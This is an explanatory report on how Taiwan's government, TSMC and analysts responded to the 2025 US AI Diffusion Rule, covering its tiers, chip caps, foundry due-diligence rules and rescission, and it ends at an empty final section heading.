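# Taiwan's official reaction to the January 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

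## What did the AI Diffusion Rule require, and where did it place Taiwan?

The AI Diffusion Rule (formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion) was a US export control regulation on advanced AI chips and the most powerful AI models. The outgoing Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May, two days before companies had to comply. The rule divided the world into three groups, commonly known as Tiers 1, 2 and 3. It put Taiwan in Tier 1 with 17 other close US partners, whose companies could keep buying advanced chips with few restrictions. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA), which oversees export controls, said this should give confidence in Taiwan's own controls. The rule mattered to Taiwan as a maker of chips as well as a buyer, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, manufactures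 the leading AI chips for the companies that design them.

### Why the United States controls AI chips, and how its rules reach Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce agency that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It expected Chinese military and intelligence services to use AI for faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the controls to more countries, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated.

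BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the reasons for going further. US agencies had concluded that more capable models would help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons and mount cyberattacks. Training such a model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so a government that controls where large clusters of chips go can influence where the models are developed. BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries that the existing controls did not cover, and concluded that only a worldwide requirement would let it examine any suspicious sale. It wrote that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when the destination was "a U.S. ally with a robust export control system." Tier 1 membership therefore meant that BIS considered the risk in a country comparatively low, but not zero.

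A chip made in Taiwan may go to its buyer without ever entering the United States. US export regulations can still cover it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad if certain US technology, software or equipment went into producing them. For advanced chips, the rule has two tests. The chip must be powerful enough to appear on the US control list, and its production must have depended on the specified US technology or tools. It must also be going to a covered destination, which before January 2025 meant one of several listed groups of countries. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced those groups with the word "worldwide," according to the US law firm Covington.

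From then on, an advanced chip that a Taiwanese foundry made with US tools fell under US jurisdiction wherever it was going, even if the buyer was in Taiwan. This made the sale subject to any US license requirement for that kind of chip and destination, but did not by itself block the sale. The AI Diffusion Rule created such a requirement for every destination.

### A license requirement for every country, then exceptions

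BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The worldwide requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and high computing power for their size. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI work when BIS wrote the rule, has a TPP of about 15,800.

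The rule also required a license to export certain model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The requirement covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Models with published weights were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best published one. BIS placed no new restriction on using a model through an app or online interface.

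The exceptions to these requirements created the three tiers. Tier 1 had 18 partners: Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and because they had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. It gave these reasons for the list as a whole, without assessing Taiwan separately.

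*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, sorts the 18 into intelligence partners, close Western or NATO allies, and "semiconductor heavyweights" (Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands). Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal are all NATO members but are not on the list. CSIS inferred that Washington had applied a second, unofficial criterion and wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement resembled its own. This inference fits the first of BIS's stated reasons, but Taiwan's importance in chip manufacturing would explain its place on the list about as well.

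A new exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization allowed sales to Tier 1 buyers without a license. It applied only if the buyer was located in a Tier 1 country and both the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered in Tier 1 countries. A Taiwanese cloud company would have qualified, but the Taipei subsidiary of a company from Singapore, a Tier 2 country, would have needed a license or another exception.

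The buyer also had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1 without BIS authorization, not to rent those companies enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold, and not to use the chips for prohibited purposes. If a buyer received 253 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s), the seller had to send the certificate to BIS. The most advanced chips also had to come from designers that complied with a companion regulation, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

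BIS described the effect on Tier 1 as "minimal changes", which was fair in practice. The legal change was larger, because ordinary sales to Taiwanese companies would now have depended on an exception that BIS could later narrow.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its strict controls on them and would deny license applications by default. All other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, fell into Tier 2.

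Two further exceptions applied in both Tier 1 and Tier 2. One let any buyer import a small quantity of chips each year. The other, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, let private companies receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train AI models on them. This exception was meant to keep the rule from disrupting supply chains that pass through several countries.

### The limits on Tier 2

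The rule set Tier 2's ceilings in total processing performance (TPP). CSIS converted them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Limit | TPP in the rule | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| Country cap, for 2025 to 2027 together | 790 million | 49,901 |
| Country cap after an agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
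| Vetted company, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| Vetted company, per country, end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

The limit of 50,000 chips per country cited in press reports is the figure in the second row, rounded. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gave it as up to 50,000 chips per country, expandable to 100,000, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. CSIS calculated its figure of 49,901 by dividing 790 million by about 15,831, the TPP of one H100, and rounds it to 50,000 elsewhere in its analysis.

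The cap applied to computing power, a detail the rounded version tends to omit, so the number of chips it allowed depended on the model. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 13,000 of the GB300s that followed. The cap covered the total installed from 2025 to the end of 2027, not each year separately. A country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait to install more, although chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting.

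The cap on Tier 2 countries did not cover small orders or the chips of companies that BIS had vetted as National Validated End Users (last two rows of the table). Each of these companies had its own allowance in each country, which BIS set about one generation behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

### How UVEU status worked

A Taiwanese company that wanted to build data centers in Malaysia or India could have applied for Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status, which was open only to companies with headquarters in the United States or a Tier 1 country. A single authorization let the holder build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3 without applying for each shipment, as long as it met limits on where its computing power was located. According to BIS's press release of 13 January, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible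 Diffusion* (2025), a holder had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in the United States and Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. US companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

The text of the rule sets the same limits but states them the other way round. A UVEU could not place "more than 25%" of its computing power outside Tier 1 and the United States, or "more than 7%" in any one country outside that group, and a US company could not place more than half outside the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) is slightly too strict when it describes the rule as barring "7% or more," because exactly 7% was allowed. The percentages applied to all the controlled computing power owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries combined.

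For example, a Taiwanese company with UVEU status that owned 100,000 H100-equivalents could place at most 25,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 7,000 in any one country. It would therefore need at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full allowance. It could split the other 75,000 in any proportion among Tier 1 countries and the United States, because Taiwanese companies did not have to keep a minimum at home. A US company of the same size would have had to keep at least 50,000 in the United States.

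Because the limits were shares of a company's total computing power, they favored large owners. To put 10,000 H100-equivalents into a single Tier 2 country, a company needed about 143,000 in total. Chips sent to a UVEU did not count against the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company with more than about 713,000 H100-equivalents could therefore have installed more in one Tier 2 country than that country's entire ordinary allocation.

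The status came with 19 certification and policy requirements, by CSIS's count, covering matters such as staff vetting, the security of chips in transit and their disposal. A holder had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data center and could not train models above the 10^26 threshold outside Tier 1 without permission. A Tier 1 company that did not want the status could still apply for individual licenses to ship chips to its own sites in Tier 2. According to Covington's summary, BIS would have reviewed those applications with a presumption of approval and no country cap.

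### From announcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, the day it was announced, and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. Companies and governments had until 15 May to comment. Compliance was also due by 15 May, except for a few security requirements that BIS deferred to January 2026. The official rulemaking record, BIS (2025), shows 67 comments.

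On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) states that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies with new regulation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." The last objection concerned Tier 2. The department did not criticize the choice of Tier 1 partners or mention Taiwan.

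The announcement left the rule in the regulations, but Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS said a formal repeal and a replacement would follow. Exporters were unsure which older controls still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved some of them within the regulations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how BIS resolved one such question on 31 May 2026. BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another Tier 3 country still needed a license wherever those companies operated, because that requirement dated from 2023.

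BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the interim rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. In place of the tiers, BIS restored its earlier license requirements for countries of concern, extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and required a license for chips bound for data centers that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other Tier 3 countries.

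## What did Taiwanese officials say, and did they lobby before the rule was rescinded?

Taiwan's official reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule seems to have been one short statement from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, two days after the announcement. The ministry treated Tier 1 status as a good sign about Taiwan's export controls. From then until the rule was rescinded in May 2025, Taiwanese officials and lawmakers were in frequent contact with Washington, but reports of those contacts concern tariffs, trade and chip smuggling. None shows Taiwan asking the United States to change, keep or drop the rule.

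### The ministry's statement of 15 January

Reuters' *Taiwan says exclusion from new US curbs on AI tech* (2025) reported the ministry's statement that Taiwan's place in Tier 1 "should give confidence about our government's management and controls". It said the same of Taiwanese companies' compliance with the law. The ministry added that it had continued to invite US officials and industry professionals to Taiwan to help companies "understand relevant regulatory laws and trends". Reuters linked this to the US restrictions on AI technology in force since 2022.

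No Chinese original has turned up online, so the wording comes from Reuters' English version. This leaves some doubt about "should", since the Chinese equivalent, like the English word, can mean either "ought to" or "probably". The ministry may have meant that the listing ought to reassure people about Taiwan's controls, or that Washington had presumably chosen Taiwan because it already trusted those controls.

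Reuters also said Taiwan had an "exclusion" from the new curbs and "unlimited access" to US AI technology. Neither phrase appears in its quotes from the ministry, and both overstate Taiwan's legal position, since Tier 1 buyers still depended on a license exception with conditions.

The ministry's comments on government controls were close to Washington's explanation. In its first report on the rule, Taiwan News cited a senior US official who said that first-tier countries had sound systems for protecting technology. The ministry went further than Washington in claiming that Taiwanese companies obeyed the law. BIS's reasons for the list were about governments and technology "ecosystems", and it had made no finding that the companies were compliant. The timing of the claim was also awkward, because the year before, TSMC had suspended shipments to a Chinese customer, Sophgo, after one of its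 chips turned up in a Huawei processor.

The ministry's remark about inviting US officials has some support. Taipei Times' *US to brief firms on chip controls*, apparently from early 2024, describes plans for US officials to brief suppliers in Taiwan's science parks, including TSMC, on new export controls that March. The companies could ask questions, and the stated aim was to help them avoid sanctions. An agency of the ministry announced the briefings, but the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), the de facto US embassy, organized them.

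The ministry itself hosted an online session on 10 December 2024, five weeks before its statement. The event notice, Taiwan Institute of Economic Research's *2024 美國對外投資審查法規新制及出口管制最新進度說明會* (2024), lists 90 minutes on US export controls and a new US rule about investment in sensitive technologies abroad. It names no speakers, but the use of English with Chinese interpretation suggests that some were foreign. Companies therefore had opportunities to learn the US rules, though attendance at briefings is weak evidence that they followed them.

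The reported statement contains no forecast for TSMC or Taiwan's exports, no opinion on the rule's limits on Tier 2 countries, and no request to Washington. Reuters quoted only fragments, so a fuller text might have covered some of this. But Reuters would probably have reported a request to Washington or a warning about exports, since either would have been bigger news than an expression of confidence.

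### An adviser's warning, and silence elsewhere

Lee-Feng Chien, an adviser to the Economic Development Council of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, was more pointed. He said that leaving Taiwan out of the favored group would have affected exports of TSMC-made chips and ultimately hurt the United States, according to Lin and Hsiao's *Biden's final AI regulations target closed models, spark open-source debate*, published in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES on 15 January. The ministry had attributed Taiwan's Tier 1 status to its good controls, whereas Chien's remark implies that Washington also had a practical interest in granting it.

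The article does not explain how the harm would have happened. The tiers applied to the buyers and destinations of chips, not the foundries that made them, so demotion to Tier 2 would have affected Taiwanese buyers of AI chips more directly than TSMC's shipments to customers in the United States. Chien may have been thinking of wider disruption to a supply chain in which chips pass through several Taiwanese companies, although the rule had a manufacturing exception for such transfers.

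Chien also argued that controlling who could buy chips was easier than overseeing the data centers that used them. He expected further US measures to keep foreigners from getting unauthorized access to restricted chips and computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule partly did this by limiting how much computing power a Tier 1 buyer could rent to outsiders.

None of this was government policy. Chien advised a council, and the article does not present him as speaking for the cabinet or the ministry that administers export controls.

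Asked at a news conference on 10 January about the tariffs that Donald Trump had promised to impose, the economy minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, said that "the impact will be small" because nobody could replace Taiwan's lead in advanced chipmaking, according to Taipei Times. He was not discussing export controls, though the remark could be mistaken for a prediction about the rule, which was announced three days later.

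The stories in Reuters, Taiwan News and DIGITIMES include no comment from the premier, the foreign ministry or the National Science and Technology Council. Taiwan News quoted only Americans in its first report, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan. This is a small sample of mostly English-language coverage, and a Taiwanese minister could easily have commented on the rule in Chinese without these outlets reporting it.

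The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, published a report on chip exports to China, dated 21 March 2025, that does not mention the rule. The *調查報告* ("Investigation Report") recounts the US chip restrictions of 2022 and 2023 and warns that the US could retaliate against Taiwan if Washington thought it was helping China's technological development. The omission may be due to timing, because the investigators last consulted many of their online sources on 2 January, before the rule existed. The public version also withholds one of the report's three findings.

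### Taiwan's contacts with Washington before the rescission

Taiwan did lobby the new Trump administration, but about tariffs. Focus Taiwan's *Economics officials to meet with Trump's team to avoid 100% tariff* (2025) reported on 8 February that two senior officials from the Ministry of Economic Affairs would travel to Washington to try to prevent tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips. The two governments opened trade talks by video on 11 April and then met in person. Vice Premier Cheng hoped dialogue would lead to a consensus on trade, according to FAPA, a Taiwanese American advocacy group.

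These priorities made sense for Taiwan. A tariff of that size threatened its largest industry, while the AI Diffusion Rule gave Taiwanese companies better terms than companies in most other countries. The government therefore had little reason to use its limited time with US officials on the rule. This is an inference from Taiwan's interests, and no Taiwanese official is known to have said so.

The ministry's export control staff had a chance to discuss the rule with foreign colleagues at the Asian Export Control Seminar, which Japan hosted from 18 to 20 February. Nearly 190 people from 22 countries, including the United States, attended. Two staff members of the ministry's International Trade Administration wrote an official travel report on the event, *出席114年「第31屆亞洲出口管制研討會」報告* (洪 and 呂, 2025). It summarizes presentations on subjects such as technology transfer, licensing and enforcement,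 and does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule.

They recommended that Taiwan hold active dialogue with the United States, the European Union and Japan, keep its list of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) up to date, and explain new export rules so that policy changes would not expose Taiwanese companies to international sanctions. They advised adapting to other countries' rules and did not suggest that Taiwan try to change them.

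On 1 May, two weeks before companies had to comply with the rule, seven lawmakers from Taiwan's three main parties visited BIS, the agency that wrote it. This was the closest documented contact with the agency. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the lawmakers' trip was meant to address issues including US tariffs. One of them, Wang Ting-yu of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, described the meeting afterwards.

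Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan legislators talk chips at U.S. Commerce Department* (2025) gives Wang's account. BIS raised concerns that Chinese goods were passing as products of other countries ("origin washing") and that advanced Taiwanese chips were reaching restricted buyers through illicit channels. The lawmakers proposed that the two sides' law enforcement agencies cooperate. Wang argued that Taiwan's exclusion from Interpol made it hard to trace buyers who obtained chips indirectly. He agreed that the chips had to be kept from China, saying Taiwan did not want them to reach "a third party aiming missiles at our country."

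The meeting fits poorly with the ministry's statement in January. BIS had put Taiwan in its most trusted group, yet three and a half months later BIS officials told Taiwanese visitors that they were concerned about diversion from Taiwan. The account is limited evidence about lobbying because it comes from one participant, and the visitors were legislators, mostly from opposition parties, who could not speak for the cabinet. The AI Diffusion Rule may also have come up without Wang mentioning it.

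### Who did lobby

US technology companies attacked the rule from the start. Nvidia called it "misguided" in a statement on 13 January, and Oracle had criticized the plan on its blog earlier that month. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents the US chip industry, said he was "deeply disappointed" that the government had rushed out such a large change just before a presidential transition. *Tech industry slams Biden's new AI chip rules* (Wen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported his remarks.

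The campaign continued under Trump. In March the industry group TechNet asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to review the rule, warning in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the limits could significantly shrink the world market for American-designed chips. TSMC makes many of those chips, so it had a commercial interest in the same argument.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) filed formal comments with BIS on 15 April. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) summarizes the 11-page submission, in which the SIA called the rule "poorly calibrated" and objected that the government had not formally consulted the industry. The SIA expected the controls to affect many mainstream computing projects, although BIS had said they would not affect most AI technology. It also objected to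 the tiers because exporters would have to follow them in addition to an established set of country groups.

Unlike companies that wanted the rule rescinded, the AI developer Anthropic told BIS on 29 April that it "strongly supports" the framework. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) recommended that the administration keep and strengthen the rule. Taiwan could have filed a similar comment to defend its Tier 1 status.

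The governments that objected were those the rule treated less well. Boak and O'Brien (2025), in *Biden's administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips*, reported concern from European Union officials about restrictions that would affect 120 countries, and named Mexico, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland among those that could face limited access. The rule also divided the EU's single market by placing only ten of its 27 members in Tier 1, a grievance Taiwan did not share.

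The 67 comments in the BIS docket could still include a Taiwanese one, because the reporting on the SIA's filing does not show whether any of the others came from a Taiwanese company, trade association or government office. The US-Taiwan Business Council, an American association, wrote to BIS in May, but its submission was for a separate investigation into semiconductor imports (US-Taiwan Business Council, *Testimony*, 2025). Some organizations may also have planned to comment on the AI Diffusion Rule near the 15 May deadline, but no longer had a reason to after the Commerce Department announced the rescission on 13 May.

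Private lobbying would be harder to detect. Taiwan and the United States have no formal diplomatic relations and conduct much of their business through unofficial offices whose conversations rarely become public. Companies also talk to one another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arrived in Taiwan on 14 January to meet TSMC and other partners, and *Jensen Huang visits Taiwan amid AI chip export ban* (Chen and Hsiao, 2025) gave concerns about the new controls as one reason for the trip. Any Taiwanese effort to secure a place in Tier 1 would have mattered most before 13 January, while the list was still open. There is no public evidence of such an effort, but if one had succeeded, Taiwan would have had little reason to complain afterwards.

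Taiwanese officials also seem not to have commented on the rescission. On 16 May, three days after the announcement, Kuo met Texas Governor Greg Abbott in Austin to discuss cooperation on semiconductors and AI. *Trump administration rescinds Biden AI chip export rule* (Ground News, 2025), a news aggregator page, lists a report of the meeting among its articles on the end of the rule, but its summary does not connect the two. Kuo is not known to have commented on losing the Tier 1 status that his ministry had cited in January as grounds for confidence.

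## What would the rule have changed for TSMC, chip exports and overseas data centers?

No Taiwanese official is known to have estimated what the AI Diffusion Rule would have done to Taiwan's economy. The assessments come from TSMC, analysts and journalists, most of whom expected little direct harm to Taiwan. TSMC's statements mainly concerned the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a companion regulation that BIS released on 15 January 2025, two days after the tier system. Foundries had to comply with it from 31 January. The tier limits never applied, so nobody could test the forecasts about Tier 2 countries.

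### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

A foundry may not know how powerful a customer's finished product will be. Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in AI chips. BIS later concluded that some chips with fewer transistors were also powerful enough to need a license. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from examining the design file.

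BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore shifted the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies had to presume that any logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) made at the 16/14 nanometer node or below was a controlled AI chip for data centers. The AI Diffusion Rule had just created a license requirement for such chips in every country, so the presumption mattered wherever the chip was going. There were three ways to overcome it:

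- BIS had approved or "authorized" the chip's designer, who stated that its performance was below the control threshold.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Tier 3, and confirmed that the finished package was below a transistor limit.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list did the work and gave the same confirmation.

The limit was 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it would rise to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The count was the total for all dies in the package, with each die's area multiplied by the number of transistors the manufacturing process could fit into a square millimeter. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, for example, one 300-square-millimeter die would reach the limit, as would two 150-square-millimeter dies packaged together.

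An AI chip such as the Nvidia H100 remained under export controls no matter who designed it. Its seller could use the license exceptions for Tier 1 buyers and for manufacturing only if an approved or authorized company had designed the chip.

The rule favored chip designers headquartered in Taiwan or a listed partner country. Until 13 April 2026, they counted as authorized without applying, unless they were located in a Tier 3 country or had a parent company there. Each designer had to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry sent to BIS every quarter with a vetting form and the quantities sold. After that date, a designer had to apply for approved status and would remain authorized for only 180 days after applying.

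MediaTek and Realtek, two Taiwanese designers, were among the 33 companies on BIS's first approved list, as were Nvidia, Apple and AMD. The approved packagers included TSMC, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), ASE, Powertech and other Taiwanese companies. BIS said it trusted designers from Taiwan and the partner countries because these places belonged to multilateral export control regimes, had the authority to control key goods, or otherwise had an incentive to ensure compliance. It did not say which reason applied to Taiwan.

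The compliance work fell mainly on the foundries. In BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the agency was "holding foundries accountable for verifying that their chips are not being diverted." CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, concluded that the effects would be broader than the industry expected. Even a chip too weak to need a license could be held up if no one BIS accepted would vouch for it.

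### What TSMC said and did

On TSMC's earnings call on 16 January, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked how a US framework announced "overnight" would affect the company's business in China, and whether it could keep making chips for Chinese customers in areas such as crypto mining and self-driving cars (TSMC, 2025). C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, replied that the company had not finished its analysis, but that at first look the impact was "not significant. It's manageable." He said TSMC was applying for special permits for restricted customers, and he was confident that these customers would get some permission if their chips were not for AI.

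Wei's answer was mainly about the foundry controls, which BIS had released in Washington only hours earlier. The tier system was already three days old. Chan's examples were Chinese customers' non-AI chips, which the foundry controls could catch but which had little to do with the tiers. TrendForce's *TSMC* (2025), a report by the Taiwanese market research firm's news service, likewise linked the remark to controls on chips at 14 and 16 nanometers. TSMC's moderator had restated the question as being about the various export restrictions announced that week, so the answer may also have covered the tiers. Still, Wei's "manageable" is weak evidence of what TSMC thought about limits on data centers in Malaysia or India.

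His confidence was plausible because TSMC had already given up the most sensitive part of its Chinese business. It had stopped shipping AI chips at 7 nanometers and below to China in December 2024, according to TrendForce's *Biden's AI Chip Export Curbs in the Works* (2025). The new rule therefore mainly threatened chips for other uses.

TSMC was more guarded in its 2024 annual report. It wrote that it might need a license to ship products made at 16 nanometers or below "to any global destination unless specific conditions are met," that shipments of some products could be delayed or prohibited, and that its financial results could suffer. The passage covers the foundry rule's presumption but not the Tier 2 caps. It does not contradict Wei, since companies use this part of an annual report to list risks regardless of how likely they are. TSMC also wrote that expanded export controls had not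 materially affected its results up to the report's publication.

The change reportedly affected Chinese customers sooner. Wang reported for DIGITIMES, in *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms*, that from 31 January, the day compliance with the foundry rule began, Chinese designers' chips at 16/14 nanometers and below had to be packaged by a BIS-approved company. TSMC would stop shipments unless it received a copy of the packager's certification. Wang's source was the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, which cited executives at the affected design companies, not a TSMC announcement.

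The reported requirement closely matches the rule. Chinese designers could not become approved or authorized, so they could overcome the presumption only through the packaging of their chips. No Chinese packaging company was on the approved list. TSMC may have gone further than BIS required for some orders. CSIS cites reports that TSMC halted shipments of chips packaged at plants in China even when an approved company owned the plant.

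China accounted for 9% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2025, down seven percentage points from a year earlier, according to Wccftech's *Trump Admin's Restrictions On Chipmaker TSMC's China Equipment Imports*. The foundry rule may have contributed to the drop. The earlier halt in AI chip shipments would have too, and rapid growth in sales to American AI companies would have reduced China's share even if sales to China had held steady.

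### Chips into Taiwan, and servers out of it

The most direct effect of Tier 1 status would have been to let Taiwanese companies keep buying any number of chips for use in Taiwan.

The rule would have affected exports more, because the limits depended on the buyer's location and nationality. Suppose TSMC made a batch of Nvidia chips, a Taiwanese company built them into servers, and a Malaysian cloud company bought the servers. The manufacturing steps in Taiwan could have gone ahead under the license exceptions. The final shipment would have needed a license that counted against Malaysia's cap, unless the order was small or BIS had vetted the buyer. Any effect on TSMC would have been indirect, through fewer orders from Nvidia.

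On 16 January, ABC News wrote in *Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC posts 57% surge in profit* that the rules could affect demand for AI chips from companies like TSMC. The reporter inferred this and did not estimate the size of the effect.

In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an assessment for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) thought the rule might not meaningfully reduce total shipments of AI chips, because construction would shift to Tier 1 countries and to large US cloud companies operating abroad. Most existing and planned AI data center capacity was already in Tier 1 or the United States. For Taiwan, this would have changed who bought its chips and servers more than it reduced orders.

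But by their analysis, a single cluster of the newest chips, an investment of about $1 billion, could have used up a country's entire ordinary allocation. They also expected the limits to hamper Nvidia, TSMC's customer. However, buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, who had previously needed a license for any quantity of controlled chips, could have bought small quantities without one.

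TSMC also had too little capacity for the advanced packaging used in AI chips to meet customers' needs, Wei said on the January call. In the short term, capacity freed by a canceled Tier 2 project would probably have gone to another customer. That would have become less likely as TSMC expanded.

In February 2025, TrendForce's *DeepSeek Will Gradually Push the Proportion of AI Inference Closer to 50%* (2025) projected that worldwide shipments of AI servers, many of which Taiwanese companies assemble, would grow by 28% that year, or by 20 to 25% in a worse case. The gap between the two cases does not measure the effect of the AI Diffusion Rule alone, because TrendForce also considered other uncertainties, including the preparation of Nvidia's new server racks and the effect of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose efficient models had raised doubts about future demand for chips.

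### Owning a data center in Malaysia, or building servers there

Malaysia is the clearest example of how the rule would have affected Taiwanese companies abroad. Patel and colleagues counted about three gigawatts of data center capacity under construction there. Malaysia's ordinary allocation of about 50,000 H100s would have used only about 70 megawatts, or just over 2% of that capacity, if each chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts. Using the rest would have required vetted companies, small orders or less powerful chips.

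A Taiwanese company that owned a data center in Malaysia could have applied for Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status, which was meant for data centers that own their computing capacity, according to a US government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. However, the 7% limit for any one Tier 2 country made the status nearly useless to a small owner. A company with 10,000 H100-equivalents in Taiwan could have placed only about 750 in Malaysia, while the exception for small orders would have allowed it 1,699 a year without special status.

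For a larger site, such a company could have sought National Validated End User status or an individual license. Because its headquarters are in Taiwan, the license would have been exempt from Malaysia's country cap, which a Malaysian competitor would have had to share with other local buyers.

Analysts paid more attention to American owners of overseas data centers. Patel and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's planned investments would bring it close to the 7% limit in Malaysia and that Oracle was far over the limits, although they thought most large US cloud companies would stay comfortably below them. TrendForce's *U.S. AI Chip Controls Are Coming* cited a similar prediction in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times that the rule would significantly affect US companies' plans for overseas data centers. These companies buy servers from Taiwanese manufacturers, who could have lost an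 order if a site in Malaysia were canceled, even if no Taiwanese company owned part of it.

Wiwynn, a Taiwanese server maker, assembles servers in Malaysia for other companies to use. Its plant in Johor, in southern Malaysia, began mass-producing server racks in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*. Wiwynn had the largest manufacturing operation in Malaysia of any Taiwanese server maker.

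Wiwynn's assembly work fell under the manufacturing exception, and UVEU status would not have suited it. The exception, BIS's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* (2025), covers chips on their way to a final user outside Tier 3, so Nvidia chips could have entered the Johor plant without an individual license. When a finished server left the plant, the rules for its buyer would have applied. A server bound for a Malaysian cloud company could have needed a license, but the Tier 2 limits did not apply to servers bound for US data centers. Wiwynn's main commercial risk was weaker demand from customers in Tier 2 countries, and it would also have had more work documenting where each server went.

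Later measures drew more explicit warnings about Taiwanese server makers. In July 2025, two months after the rescission, Washington was reportedly considering a license requirement for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand* (2025) relayed a warning from Taiwan's Economic Daily News that this could disrupt production at Wiwynn and at Quanta, which makes AI server motherboards in Thailand. The warning was about a different proposal, so it is not evidence that the AI Diffusion Rule, which had a manufacturing exception, would have stopped the same factories.

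### Low costs so far, and more leverage for Washington

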